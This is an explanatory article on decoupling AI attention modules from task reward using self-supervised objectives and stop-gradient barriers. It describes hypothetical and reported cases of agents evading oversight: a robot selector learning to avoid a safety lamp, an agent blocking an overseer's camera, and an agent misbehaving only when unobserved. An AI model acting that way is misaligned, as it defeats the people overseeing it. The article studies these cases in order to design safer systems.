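# Training attention modules on fixed self-supervised objectives, separately from task reward

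## How does a system learn where to look?

An attention module is the part of an AI system that selects which portion of the input the rest of the system receives. It can be a mask over an image, a camera that turns, or an index that picks which earlier words a language model reads. Developers usually train the module together with the rest of the system, based on how well the whole system does its task. Less often, they train it on a fixed objective computed from the data alone, so that success at the task never changes where the system looks. Researchers have built systems like this mostly to save computation, make training more stable, or reuse the module on other tasks, and rarely for safety.

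### The selector and the task network

Suppose a robot has to find a cup in a room and pick it up, but can see the room only through a small movable window. One part of the robot, the selector, decides where the window goes next but does not control the arm. Another part, the task network, receives only what the window shows and moves the arm. A single observation through the window is called a glimpse.

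In *Eye, Robot*, Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) mounted a camera on a motorised gimbal at the base of a robot arm and used one network to steer the camera and another to steer the arm. In one task, the arm must drop a towel into a bucket, but neither is in view at the start. The camera has to find the towel, keep it in view during the grasp and then turn to the bucket. Human operators demonstrated the arm movements but not the camera movements.

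Some systems that handle text divide the work in the same way. *Describing Multimedia Content using Attention-based Encoder–Decoder Networks* (Cho, Courville and Bengio, 2015) discusses translation software in which a separate network, the attention model, controls which parts of the source sentence reach the network that writes the translation.

### Soft and hard attention

Soft attention gives every part of the input a weight and passes on the weighted blend. Hard attention selects, for example, one location for the window or the k highest-scoring items in a list (the "top k"), and discards the rest.

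Soft and hard attention can share almost all their machinery. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that writes captions for images using either kind. Its selector gives each image location i a score e_i, then converts the scores into positive weights α_i that add up to one. In the soft version, the task network receives the sum of α_i a_i over all locations, where a_i is a list of numbers describing location i. In the hard version, the program picks one location at random, using the weights as probabilities, and passes on only that location's a_i. Suppose the robot's selector gives the table a weight of 0.7, the shelf 0.2 and the door 0.1. Soft attention passes on a mixture of all three in those proportions, while hard attention passes on only one of them, which is the table with probability 0.7.

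Soft attention saves no computation, as Cho and colleagues point out, because the system still processes every part of the input. It also doesn't fully exclude anything, since a low weight only reduces a part's influence. Attention through a physical window is necessarily hard. *Hard Attention Control by Mutual Information Maximization* (Sahni and Isbell, 2021) simulates such a window, which covers 6.25% of the scene in one environment. The system has to infer the rest from earlier glimpses.

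### Training a selector through soft weights

A neural network has many adjustable values, called parameters. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Training repeatedly shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, starts at the loss and works backwards through each operation that led to it. This is useful only if every operation on the path responds smoothly to small changes.

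Soft attention meets that condition. Write c for the blend that the task network receives and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to c. The chain rule of calculus then gives the gradient for the score of location i:

∂L/∂e_i = α_i · g·(a_i − c)

A training step therefore raises a location's score when moving the blend towards that location's content would lower the loss, and lowers the score when it would raise the loss. If the robot's arm misses the cup, and slightly more of the table in the blend would have reduced the miss, the step adjusts the selector's parameters so that the table gets more weight next time. The training signal comes from the arm's error, so no one has to label the table as the right place to look.

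This is the first ordinary way that task reward trains a selector. "Task reward" here means any training signal that measures success at the task, including a supervised loss. The method became standard in large part because it works well. On an English-to-French translation test that Cho and colleagues report, adding soft attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 28.45.

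Backpropagation can train a system to move a window over an image, provided the window has soft edges, so that a small shift changes the window's contents only gradually. *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) lists several vision systems that work this way, but reports that the design has become less common because researchers found it easier to train selectors that draw a location at random from learned probabilities.

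### Crediting a hard choice

When the selector makes a hard choice, such as picking the table over the shelf, a tiny change in the scores will almost always leave the pick, the glimpse and the loss unchanged. The derivative through the choice is therefore zero, so backpropagation provides no information about how to choose better.

Reinforcement learning offers a way round this. It trains a system by trial and error on a numerical score, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions, is the policy. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the goal as a policy that maximises expected cumulative reward, with later rewards counting for less. Policy-gradient methods pursue that goal by adjusting the probabilities directly. In the classic version, called REINFORCE and published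 in 1992, the system draws an action u, collects a reward R, and moves the policy's parameters φ in the direction

(R − b) · ∂ log π_φ(u)/∂φ

where π_φ(u) is the probability that the policy gave to u, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the reward to expect. If the reward beats the baseline, the action becomes more probable. If it falls short, the action becomes less probable. Nothing in the formula requires a derivative through the glimpse itself.

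Learning from outcomes is noisy, because a good outcome may follow a poor choice of where to look. To reduce the noise, Xu and colleagues used a running average of past results as their baseline, added a term that keeps the probabilities spread out, and on about half the images replaced the randomly drawn location with the soft blend. With these measures, their hard and soft versions performed about equally well.

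*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known early example of a selector trained this way. Its Recurrent Attention Model, or RAM, never receives a whole image at full resolution. Each glimpse consists of a few square patches centred on one point. Each patch is twice as wide as the one before, but all are reduced to the same number of pixels, so the picture is sharp in the middle and coarser further out. A recurrent network combines the glimpses in a memory that it carries from step to step. A small location network uses that memory to compute the centre of a probability distribution, and the system draws the next location from this distribution. After the last glimpse, the system classifies the digit in the image and receives a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise.

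The parts of RAM learn from task success in different ways. The training images are labeled, so backpropagation trains the classifier, the memory and the network that processes glimpses. The location network always learns by REINFORCE.

On 60-by-60-pixel images with a digit placed at random among fragments of other digits, RAM with eight glimpses had an error rate of 5.23%, compared with 7.83% for a convolutional network (a standard image-recognition design) of roughly the same size. On 100-by-100 images, the error rates were 10.83% and 16.51%. Mnih and colleagues did not test RAM with the same number of glimpses at random locations, so these results do not show how much of the improvement came from learning where to look. The glimpse paths do show the system avoiding empty and cluttered regions and exploring the area around the digit.

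The second experiment is better evidence of where gaze comes from. In a game called Catch, a one-pixel ball falls down a 24-by-24 screen, bouncing off the sides, and the system moves a two-pixel paddle along the bottom. It sees sharply only within a 6-by-6-pixel window, and its only reward is 1 for a catch. After 20 million frames of training, the best version caught the ball about 85% of the time by tracking it with the window as the ball neared the bottom. The system learned this strategy entirely from the reward for catching.

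Hassler and colleagues credit RAM with the first systematic deep-learning framework for this kind of vision and note that current systems still have the same components. The training method is also still in use. A classifier described in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026) learns its eye movements by REINFORCE, with correct classifications as the reward. Systems differ mainly in the reward. Hassler and colleagues reward each glimpse by how much it reduces the task loss, so a glimpse that lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.2 gets a reward of 0.8 (before rescaling). In the towel-and-bucket robot, the camera network gets a higher reward when the arm network's predicted movement is closer to the human operator's.

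Some developers train attention without gradients. Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, present a game-playing agent that cuts the screen into patches, ranks them and keeps only the top few. Ranking and discarding block backpropagation, so they train the agent, including its patch selector, with derivative-free search, which tries out variants of the parameters and favors those that earn more task reward.

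### Objectives that leave the task out

A self-supervised objective is a training target that comes from the data itself. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes it as a pretext task built on unlabelled inputs. A common example is reconstruction, in which a network fills in a hidden part of an image and its error is measured against the original. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) cites masked autoencoders, which learn by restoring images that are missing a substantial portion of their patches. No person has to label anything, because the hidden pixels are the right answer.

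Filling in gaps does not by itself determine where to point a window, but a small change to the objective fixes this. The robot can keep an internal model of the room, and the selector can earn reward for pointing the window at places the model predicts badly. Sahni and Isbell train their selector on this principle. The reward formula would be the same whether the robot was looking for a cup or sweeping the floor. They contrast this with the approach of Mnih and colleagues, which yields a gaze policy specific to one task.

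To count as fixed, an objective must have a formula that is set before training, stays the same throughout, and contains no term for task success. The objective's value can still change. As the robot's model of the room improves, familiar corners stop producing errors and the selector scores higher by looking elsewhere. A reconstruction loss plus even a small multiple of the task loss does not qualify, and such sums are common. One class of methods in Echchahed and Castro's survey trains extra predictions alongside the main task. A paper can therefore describe its attention module as self-supervised even though task reward also shapes it.

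*EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the camera robot that is a borderline case. A low-level gaze policy learns to point two simulated eyes at a named object. Its reward is the negative of the distance between the point of gaze and the object's position in the room. This formula is fixed and does not depend on whether the arm succeeds. However, the training is not purely self-supervised, because a separate detection model locates the objects using a list that people drew up for each task, which brings in knowledge of the task.

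### The set-up in two losses

The selector has parameters φ, and the task network has parameters θ. The task loss L_task(θ, φ) measures how badly the whole system does its job. It depends on φ as well as θ because what the robot sees affects how well the arm moves. The self-supervised loss L_self(φ) is computed from the data alone. φ also includes the parameters of any auxiliary parts this loss needs, such as a network that fills in hidden pixels.

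In ordinary training both sets of parameters follow the task loss. With η for the size of a training step:

θ ← θ − η · ∂L_task/∂θ

φ ← φ − η · ∂L_task/∂φ

For a hard choice, a policy-gradient estimate takes the place of the derivative in the lower line. Decoupling means replacing that line:

φ ← φ − η · ∂L_self/∂φ

The task network still adapts to the selector's output, but its performance no longer affects how the selector is trained, even though L_task would often be lower if it did.

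Developers can keep the task's training signal out of the selector in three ways. A stop-gradient barrier between the selector and the task network passes the selector's output forward unchanged but blocks the training signal on its way back, so both networks can train side by side. Separate pretraining trains the selector on L_self alone, before or apart from any training on the task. A frozen policy is a selector whose parameters stop changing before the task network starts to train.

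Pretraining and freezing often go together, but pretraining alone does not guarantee that a gaze policy stays separate from task reward. Kerr and colleagues pretrain their camera network to find objects and then continue training it on the arm's success, so the final gaze policy still depends on task reward. Freezing can also cover only part of a selector. Hari and colleagues freeze the low-level gaze policy once it can hold any listed object in view, then train a second network to choose which object it looks at. The second network's reward is the accuracy of the arm's predicted movements, so task success still determines whether the robot looks at the cup or the straw.

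## Why keep task reward away from the part that chooses what to see?

The safety argument is that reward training adjusts the selector according to what happens after it looks, so a selector with enough capacity could learn to choose glimpses for their later effects. It would then be planning, although it was meant only to sense, and engineers who think of it as a sensor might never check for this. Training the selector on a fixed self-supervised objective removes the signal that would have favored such plans. Some steps of this argument follow from the mathematics of training, but others are empirical claims with little direct evidence.

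### A gaze that avoids bad news

Suppose the robot earns one point for every cup it puts away, and a lamp by the door turns red when a person enters the room. If the red lamp appears in the camera window, a safety routine stops the arm and ends the episode (one run of the task). Four cups remain, and the lamp is red half the time. After a glimpse at the shelf, the robot earns four points. After a glimpse at the door, it earns four if the lamp is off and none if it is red, which averages two. If the selector picks the door and the shelf equally often, the average reward is three, which serves as the baseline b.

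REINFORCE scales each update by R − b, which is +1 after a glimpse at the shelf. After a glimpse at the door it is +1 or −3, depending on the lamp, and averages −1. Training therefore makes glimpses at the door rarer, and the arm keeps moving while a person is in the room. This happens even though nobody rewarded the robot for ignoring people, because the selector only has to learn a habit of not turning towards the door, which takes no foresight.

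The example is hypothetical, but *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to it in a simple simulation. An agent pushed blocks into a hole, under a camera set to end the episode after the first block. When training gave actions credit for rewards many steps later, the agent learned to block the camera's view with one block and then score with both. It did not learn this when training counted only the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful each action would be later. The experiment does not test whether a selector would learn to turn away its own view, because the camera belonged to the overseer.

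On real robots, the known effects of task reward on gaze are useful. For example, it led Kerr and colleagues' robot camera to search for long periods and switch targets without explicit training to do either. The same process would teach the robot to avoid the lamp if doing so increased its reward.

### From habit to planning

The next premise is that a selector with enough capacity will go beyond habits and choose glimpses by predicting what they lead to. The best evidence that reward training can produce planning comes from a whole agent rather than a selector alone. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network has no built-in model of how the game responds to moves. By the paper's definition,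 an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence its actions.

Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal activity, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the network began with an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first would have failed. When the researchers altered these internal plans, the agent's behavior changed to match. The network had therefore learned to plan from reward alone. But it saw the entire board and made every move, whereas a selector only decides what another network sees.

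In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with soft attention to play Atari games. In Ms Pacman and Alien, the agent's attention scanned ahead along paths the player might take, and the agent chose another path when the scan reached a ghost. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the agent attended to a spot some way from the player and moved when a ball or bullet crossed it. Because the same recurrent network steered the attention and chose the moves, any planning behind this apparent foresight may belong to the agent as a whole. Mott and colleagues also caution that attention maps do not necessarily explain a decision fully.

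Some selectors probably have too little capacity to learn to plan. In the newer camera robot by Hari and colleagues, the network that picks what to look at receives only the robot's joint positions, and during training it chooses from a short list of objects once every 15 frames. It can learn that the straw comes after the cup, but it has little information from which to make predictions. Nobody has shown how large a selector must be, or how much input it needs, for reward training to make it plan.

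The claim that a planning selector would escape notice is also untested. Attention is in one respect easier to inspect than most of a network, because a log of glimpses records exactly where the window went. But the log doesn't record why, so a robot that rarely looks at the door could be avoiding the lamp, or it could have learned that cups are seldom there. People have a similar weakness. *Valence & Beliefs*, an essay on human motivation, calls control over attention a loophole through which desires can shape beliefs.

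The last premise is partly true by construction. If the selector follows only the gradient of L_self, its update contains no R, so it isn't trained on the −3 that taught the robot to avoid the door. That removes one pressure towards planning, though the fixed objective might create another. None of these studies ran the decisive experiment, which would train the same selector with and without task reward and look for plans inside both versions.

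### Consequence invariance

LawZero, an AI safety research organization, is applying a similar principle to the design of an entire system. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview published in March, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a planned AI that would predict events without preferring any of them. They divide agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others, all else being equal, and to favor behavior that leads to the preferred ones. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. They argue that removing any one pillar greatly reduces the risk, and they aim for high intelligence with limited affordances and very little goal-directedness.

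A selector can only move a window, but its affordances are broader than that suggests because what it shows or leaves out changes what the arm does. Removing task reward targets the second pillar, goal-directedness.

Fornasiere and colleagues require consequence invariance to keep goals out of the predictor. This means that no update to the predictor may depend on any choice of utility function (a scoring of outcomes by how desirable they are) over the effects of its predictions. If training doesn't depend on whether a prediction led to good or bad results, it cannot bias the system's predictions towards good results.

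Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal version as part of a longer safety case. Let σ be a reshuffling of possible futures that keeps the past fixed and swaps only futures that were equally probable beforehand. Let σQ be the predictor Q with its questions relabelled to match. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

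J(σQ) = J(Q)

Suppose J scores Q₂ above Q₁ only because deploying Q₂ tends to bring about outcome A, while Q₁ tends to bring about an equally probable outcome B. Swapping A and B should reverse the ranking, so that J(σQ₂) < J(σQ₁). But invariance means neither score can change, so an objective that rewards outcomes in this way cannot be consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues concede that this property is hard to test from a system's behavior, but believe developers can write objectives that have it by definition.

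The idea also applies to a selector, although neither LawZero paper is about attention modules. If we keep a fixed set of recorded glimpses but reverse the task, so that the robot earns points for leaving cups where they are, every R changes sign, and so does the baseline. A REINFORCE update then pushes the selector in the opposite direction, while an update from L_self stays the same.

LawZero's requirement is stricter than the reversal test. Fornasiere and colleagues also exclude objectives that optimise for anticipated future performance, and want the training signal to depend only on the current prediction. Sahni and Isbell's surprise-seeking selector would pass the reversal test, but it would fail LawZero's requirement if its training included rewards from many future glimpses.

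The case for a neutral selector also applies LawZero's principle to a job that LawZero leaves to the less restricted part of its design. That design has an estimator, which assigns probabilities, and a generator, which proposes hypotheses and "directs attention to relevant features of the world". Only the estimator has to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues reason that a misleading argument from the generator does little harm if the estimator can judge it fairly. That reasoning is weaker for a hard selector, because the task network can doubt what the window shows but has no lamp reading to judge if the window never turns to the door.

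### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more selective remedy that keeps the reward but stops the agent from gaining it through certain parts of the world. They call these parts "delicate state". It is hard to specify a good reward for them, and deliberate action can easily harm them. A person's political beliefs are one example.

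Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the agent's decision, its reward and the relevant facts about the world, joined by arrows that show what affects what. In a diagram with a single decision, the agent can have an incentive to control a fact only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that fact to the reward. In the robot example, such a path leads from the glimpse through the safety routine to the points, and cutting it removes the incentive.

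Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can barge that person into the river at no cost. An agent trained in the ordinary way barges, takes the short path and collects 10. The path-specific objective instead scores each action a as

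U(a, Z_ā)

where U is the total reward, Z is the person's position, and Z_ā is the position that would have resulted from a harmless default action ā. In this calculation the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so barging gains nothing and the agent goes the long way for a reward of 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent does take the short path. It can respond to the person's position but has no incentive to change it.

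The paper does not discuss attention modules either. For the robot, the delicate state would be whether the safety routine has stopped the arm. If the default is a glimpse at the door, which stops the arm half the time, every glimpse is scored as if the arm had a 50% chance of stopping. The door and the shelf then both score two points, so the selector gains nothing by avoiding the lamp. It can still earn credit for helping the arm find cups. *Human Control* (2023) describes a closely related scheme, in which an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction without trying to influence whether it comes, and classifies it as a special case of a path-specific objective.

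Full decoupling is cruder because it cuts every path by which task reward could train the selector, including those that teach it to find cups. But it spares developers from having to draw a causal graph or decide which parts of the world are delicate, both of which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt list as difficulties. They add that experiments generally cannot measure path-specific effects that occur over several time steps, although a simulation can compute them.

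Their method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not chosen to affect it are unlikely to do harm. They tested the method in a simulated recommendation system whose users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

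Training the selector separately from task reward has the same weakness. A selector trained to seek surprise may ignore the lamp because the lamp seldom changes. The robot could then miss the warning even though it has no incentive to avoid it.

### Engineering reasons

One practical reason for decoupling is that the same selector could serve different tasks. Sahni and Isbell's selector can learn from recorded states and actions before anyone has chosen a task, so in principle developers could train it once and reuse it.

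Task reward is also often sparse. A robot that earns a point only when the cup is on the shelf may take hundreds of glimpses before it learns whether any of them helped. An objective that scores every glimpse gives far more feedback. Kerr and colleagues had only 100 to 500 human demonstrations per task, so they pretrained the camera on object search. The reward was zero while the object was out of view and rose to 1 as the camera centred it. In a separate test, a camera trained on this kind of reward found a towel outside its initial view 87% of the time, in 1.8 seconds on average. People still had to specify which object to find.

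Training can also become unstable when the selector and the task network learn together. The arm network learns to act on whatever the current gaze provides, while the gaze adjusts to the arm network's current mistakes, so each has to keep adapting to changes in the other. *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* (2023) addresses a related problem, in which poor views disrupt the training of the network that learns to act. It adds a reward based on a separate network that uses the views to infer which action the agent took. The selector loses reward when that network makes large errors, which indicate uninformative views. This stabilises joint training, but task reward still trains the selector as well.

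The main argument for training attention on task reward is performance. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* counts attention among the "actions internal to a computation", and argues that systems that learn such choices by reinforcement will outperform systems that do not. Hari and colleagues tested a robot on tasks where the object in the gripper blocked the view of wrist-mounted cameras. With reward-trained gaze and no wrist cameras, it succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 22% for a conventional system that relied on wrist cameras. The two systems also differed in how they processed images and represented movements, so reward-trained gaze accounts for only part of that gap.

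## How does a stop-gradient barrier work?

In training, a forward pass computes the network's output, and backpropagation is the backward pass that follows. The stop-gradient operator, written sg, changes only the backward pass:

sg(x) = x (going forward)

∂sg(x)/∂x = 0 (going back)

The documentation for JAX, a library for computing gradients, gives a small example. At x = 3, the function x² has the value 9 and the gradient 6. With a stop-gradient around x, the value is still 9, but the gradient is 0 because JAX treats x as a constant.

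Developers decouple a selector by applying the stop-gradient operator to its output. The chain rule then multiplies any gradient passing back through that output by zero, so none of it reaches the selector.

### One training step with two patches

Suppose an image has only two patches, with values 1 and 3. The selector has a single parameter φ and gives the first patch the weight a = σ(φ), where σ(φ) = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second patch gets 1 − a. At φ = 0 both weights are 0.5, so the task network receives the pooled value

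z = a·1 + (1 − a)·3 = 2

The task network multiplies z by its own parameter θ, which starts at 1, and so predicts 2. The correct answer is 3, and the task loss is half the squared error:

L_task = ½(θz − 3)² = 0.5

Without a barrier, the chain rule gives the selector this gradient:

∂L_task/∂φ = (θz − 3)·θ · (1 − 3) · a(1 − a) = (−1)·(−2)·(0.25) = +0.5

The first factor is the error passed back through θ, the second is the effect of a on z, and the third is the effect of φ on a. Training moves against the gradient, so φ falls and attention shifts to patch 2. That would help with the task because the prediction was too low and patch 2 has the larger value.

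Now add a self-supervised objective that favors weights of 0.8 and 0.2, perhaps because patch 1 is harder to predict from its surroundings. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

L_self = 0.8·ln(0.8/a) + 0.2·ln(0.2/(1 − a))

Its gradient with respect to φ simplifies to a − 0.8, which is −0.3. This loss pushes φ up, towards patch 1, so the two objectives disagree. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step has these results:

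| | Losses summed, no barrier | With barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on φ | 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 | −0.3 |
| φ after the step | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Weight on patch 1 | 0.495 | 0.507 |
| θ after the step | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Task loss after the step | 0.173 | 0.191 |

Without the barrier, the task gradient outweighs the self-supervised gradient and moves the selector towards patch 2. The barrier keeps the task gradient from reaching the selector, which then moves towards patch 1. The task network learns either way. Its gradient is (θz − 3)·z = −2, which takes θ from 1 to 1.2. The task loss drops from 0.5 to 0.191 with the barrier, and would drop slightly further without it.

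If training continued on this one image, both versions would end up with a = 0.8 and θ ≈ 2.14. The task network can fit a single answer perfectly from any mixture of the patches, and once its error is zero, its gradient is zero too. On a real task some error always remains, so without a barrier the task gradient keeps affecting the selector.

A loss that contains a stop-gradient is "not strictly speaking a function", according to *Smooth markets* (2020), because its supposed gradient no longer matches its value. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, by Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), warns that the resulting updates may not be the gradient of any loss. Ordinary training reduces a fixed loss, but these updates can circle indefinitely without making progress.

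The two-patch updates are not the gradient of any single loss either, but they can't circle in this way. The selector's update does not contain θ, so φ settles wherever L_self alone would take it, and the task network then trains on a fixed problem. This assumes that the task network doesn't influence the selector's training data. If the task network controls a robot arm that moves the cups, it changes that data, and the barrier doesn't prevent this.

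### The direction of a barrier

A stop-gradient blocks the loss's gradient from reaching the part of the system that produced the value inside it. Moving the operator to the other side of the loss blocks the gradient to a different part.

DreamerV3, an agent that learns a simulation of its environment and practises inside it, uses both directions. One part of the agent, the encoder, summarises what the agent currently observes. Another part, the predictor, tries to guess that summary from what came before. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, measure the mismatch with a KL divergence and include it in the training loss twice:

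KL[ sg(summary) ‖ prediction ] trains the predictor

KL[ summary ‖ sg(prediction) ] trains the encoder

The two terms have the same value, but the first is reduced by changing the predictor and the second by changing the encoder. Hafner and colleagues give the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.1, so the predictor adapts more than the encoder, which makes its summaries only slightly easier to predict.

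A stop-gradient on a selector's output keeps the task loss from training the selector. If the selector takes its input from features that the task network computes, a stop-gradient on that input keeps the self-supervised loss from training the task network. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 has a stop-gradient on the input to its indexer, the small network that picks which earlier words the model attends to. With soft attention, a stop-gradient on the input alone would not keep task reward from training the selector.

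Developers also use barriers to preserve what a network has already learned. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) started with a large model trained on images and text and attached a new network, called the action expert, that produces robot movements. In each attention layer, the action expert draws on the large model's keys, which determine how much weight each item gets, and values, which carry the content. Driess and colleagues put a stop-gradient around both, so the action expert can use what the large model has learned without changing it. *FineART* (2026), which describes a two-armed robot system with the same kind of barrier, shows mathematically that the gradient of the movement loss with respect to the large model's parameters is exactly zero.

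In one test, the robot had to put household items in a drawer in a room it had not seen in training. The version without the barrier had trouble following instructions, such as which item to pick up, and the version with it did better. The version without the barrier also performed well on a table-clearing task, so the benefit varies by task.

The barrier blocks one task loss, but the large model can still learn from the task through another. Driess and colleagues consider the barrier sensible only if the large model has its own loss that trains it to predict robot actions directly, in a coarser form. When they instead froze the large model, so that it learned nothing about robot actions, performance fell to 0% because its existing features were not sufficient. Finding out whether task reward trains a selector therefore requires tracing every loss that reaches it.

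### Hard selection and the choice of reward

A hard choice already has a derivative of zero, so a stop-gradient around it has no effect. Suppose the selector in the two-patch example has to pass a single patch to the task network and picks patch 1 with probability a. If it picks patch 1, the task network predicts 1 and the loss is 2. If it picks patch 2, the prediction is 3 and the loss is 0.

Task reward can still train the selector through REINFORCE. Let the reward be the negative of the loss, so that it is −2 for patch 1 and 0 for patch 2, with a baseline of −1. At φ = 0, the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 for picking patch 1 and −0.5 for picking patch 2. The update directions are

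patch 1: (−2 + 1)·(+0.5) = −0.5

patch 2: (0 + 1)·(−0.5) = −0.5

Whichever patch the selector picks, φ falls by 0.05 and the selector becomes more likely to choose patch 2. To decouple the selector from task reward, developers have to change the reward it receives. For example, it could receive 1 for patch 1, because a model of the scene predicts that patch badly, and 0 for patch 2. With a baseline of 0.5, both updates would then be +0.25 and φ would rise by 0.025. For a hard selector, the barrier is therefore the rule that determines which reward is credited to the choice.

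A stop-gradient in the code can be misleading here. Hafner and colleagues train DreamerV3's choice of actions with a loss whose main term is

−sg((R − v)/max(1, S)) · log π(a | s)

where R is the estimated return (the discounted sum of future rewards), v is the return the agent expected, S adjusts for the scale of returns, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The return is inside a stop-gradient, yet it still determines how far the probability of each action moves. The operator only prevents the agent from differentiating through the calculation of the return.

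Developers can even use the operator to open a path through a hard choice. *Flexible and Efficient Surrogate Gradient Modeling with Forward Gradient Injection* (2024) describes gradient bypassing, in which the backward pass goes through a different operation from the forward pass. For the two patches, let h be the hard weight on patch 1 (either 1 or 0) and a the soft weight. The expression

a + sg(h − a)

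has the value h but the derivative of a. If the selector picks patch 1, the task network receives exactly that patch, and the task gradient on φ is +1 instead of 0. Such a selector makes hard choices and has a stop-gradient in its code, but still learns directly from the task loss.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of separating the rewards. Its agent, built on DreamerV3, has one policy for exploring and another for doing tasks. The exploration policy earns only intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, for instance for reaching situations it predicts badly. The task policy earns task reward, and gradients from that reward do not reach the exploration policy or the agent's learned world model. The exploration policy resembles a selector in that it determines what the world model learns from, though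 it chooses actions rather than glimpses.

Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards and tested whether the agent could do a task before any task-directed practice in the real environment. On simulated movement tasks, many versions matched an agent trained on the task throughout. In Craftax, a game about gathering resources and crafting tools, the best version reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. For further practice on a task, they removed the barrier and let task reward update the world model too.

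### Preventing collapse

Much of the literature on stop-gradients is about a different problem, called representational collapse. Suppose a network turns each camera image into a short list of numbers and learns by predicting the list for the next image. It can predict perfectly by producing the same list every time, but that list contains no information about the images.

A common remedy is to put a stop-gradient around the target, the list for the next image. The gradient then adjusts the network only to move its prediction towards the target, not the reverse. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) proves that this prevents collapse in a simplified linear network. With φ now standing for the network's matrix of weights, the product φᵀφ keeps its initial value throughout training, so a network that starts with independent features never loses them.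 The proof assumes that the predictor is always optimal for the current features and that there is no task loss.

Stop-gradients were also tested in larger, nonlinear networks on simulated walking robots. Each network summarised its input in 50 numbers, which at the start carried 50 independent pieces of information. Without the stop-gradient, that count fell sharply during training, and the robots earned less reward. Stopping the gradient reduced both problems. In 20 maze-like puzzle tasks, however, an ordinary stop-gradient did not preserve the count. The version that preserved it also used a slowly updated copy of the network to compute the target.

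The stop-gradient that Ni and colleagues use does not keep task reward from training the network, because they add the prediction loss to the reinforcement-learning loss and train the network on the sum. Their stop-gradient sits inside the self-supervised loss, whereas a decoupling barrier sits between the selector and the task. A selector that learns by predicting its own features may need both.

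### Gradient routing

An ordinary barrier blocks the training signal for every example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, generalise it so that the block depends on the data. Let v be the output of some unit in the network, and let u range over the units that use it. For each training example, the usual chain rule gets an additional factor α:

∂L/∂v = Σ_u α_(v,u) · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

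When every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. Setting α to 0 on a connection places a stop-gradient there for that example only, and intermediate values weaken the gradient without blocking it. In code, a unit's output x becomes m·x + (1 − m)·sg(x), where m is the mask. A plain barrier around a selector is the special case where m is 0 for every example.

Cloud and colleagues used routing to confine knowledge and behavior to chosen parts of a network so that they could later remove those parts. In one experiment, they trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed the training signal for 20 virology-related words and word fragments to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. They deleted those units after training.

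Deletion alone damaged the model broadly, raising its loss by 1.687 on virology text and 1.939 on general web text. Cloud and colleagues then repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text and tried to restore its virology knowledge by retraining it on two virology examples. After that, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on virology text, compared with 0.032 on general text. The gap was almost as large when they left the 20 chosen words out of the measurement, so the deleted units had held virology knowledge beyond those words. They call this effect absorption. Once a region starts to handle part of a topic, it reduces the errors on related examples, so the rest of the network gets less training signal from them.

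A second experiment used reward to train an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a five-by-five grid. The training process could distinguish them only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under oversight. Ordinary reward training taught it to avoid the ghost under oversight and to seek out nearby ghosts otherwise. Cloud and colleagues instead routed the updates from observed diamonds and observed ghosts to separate modules, then used only the diamond module. With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as the alternatives did with 30%. The network that chose between the modules during training, the closest thing to a selector in this design, still learned from reward in the episodes without oversight.

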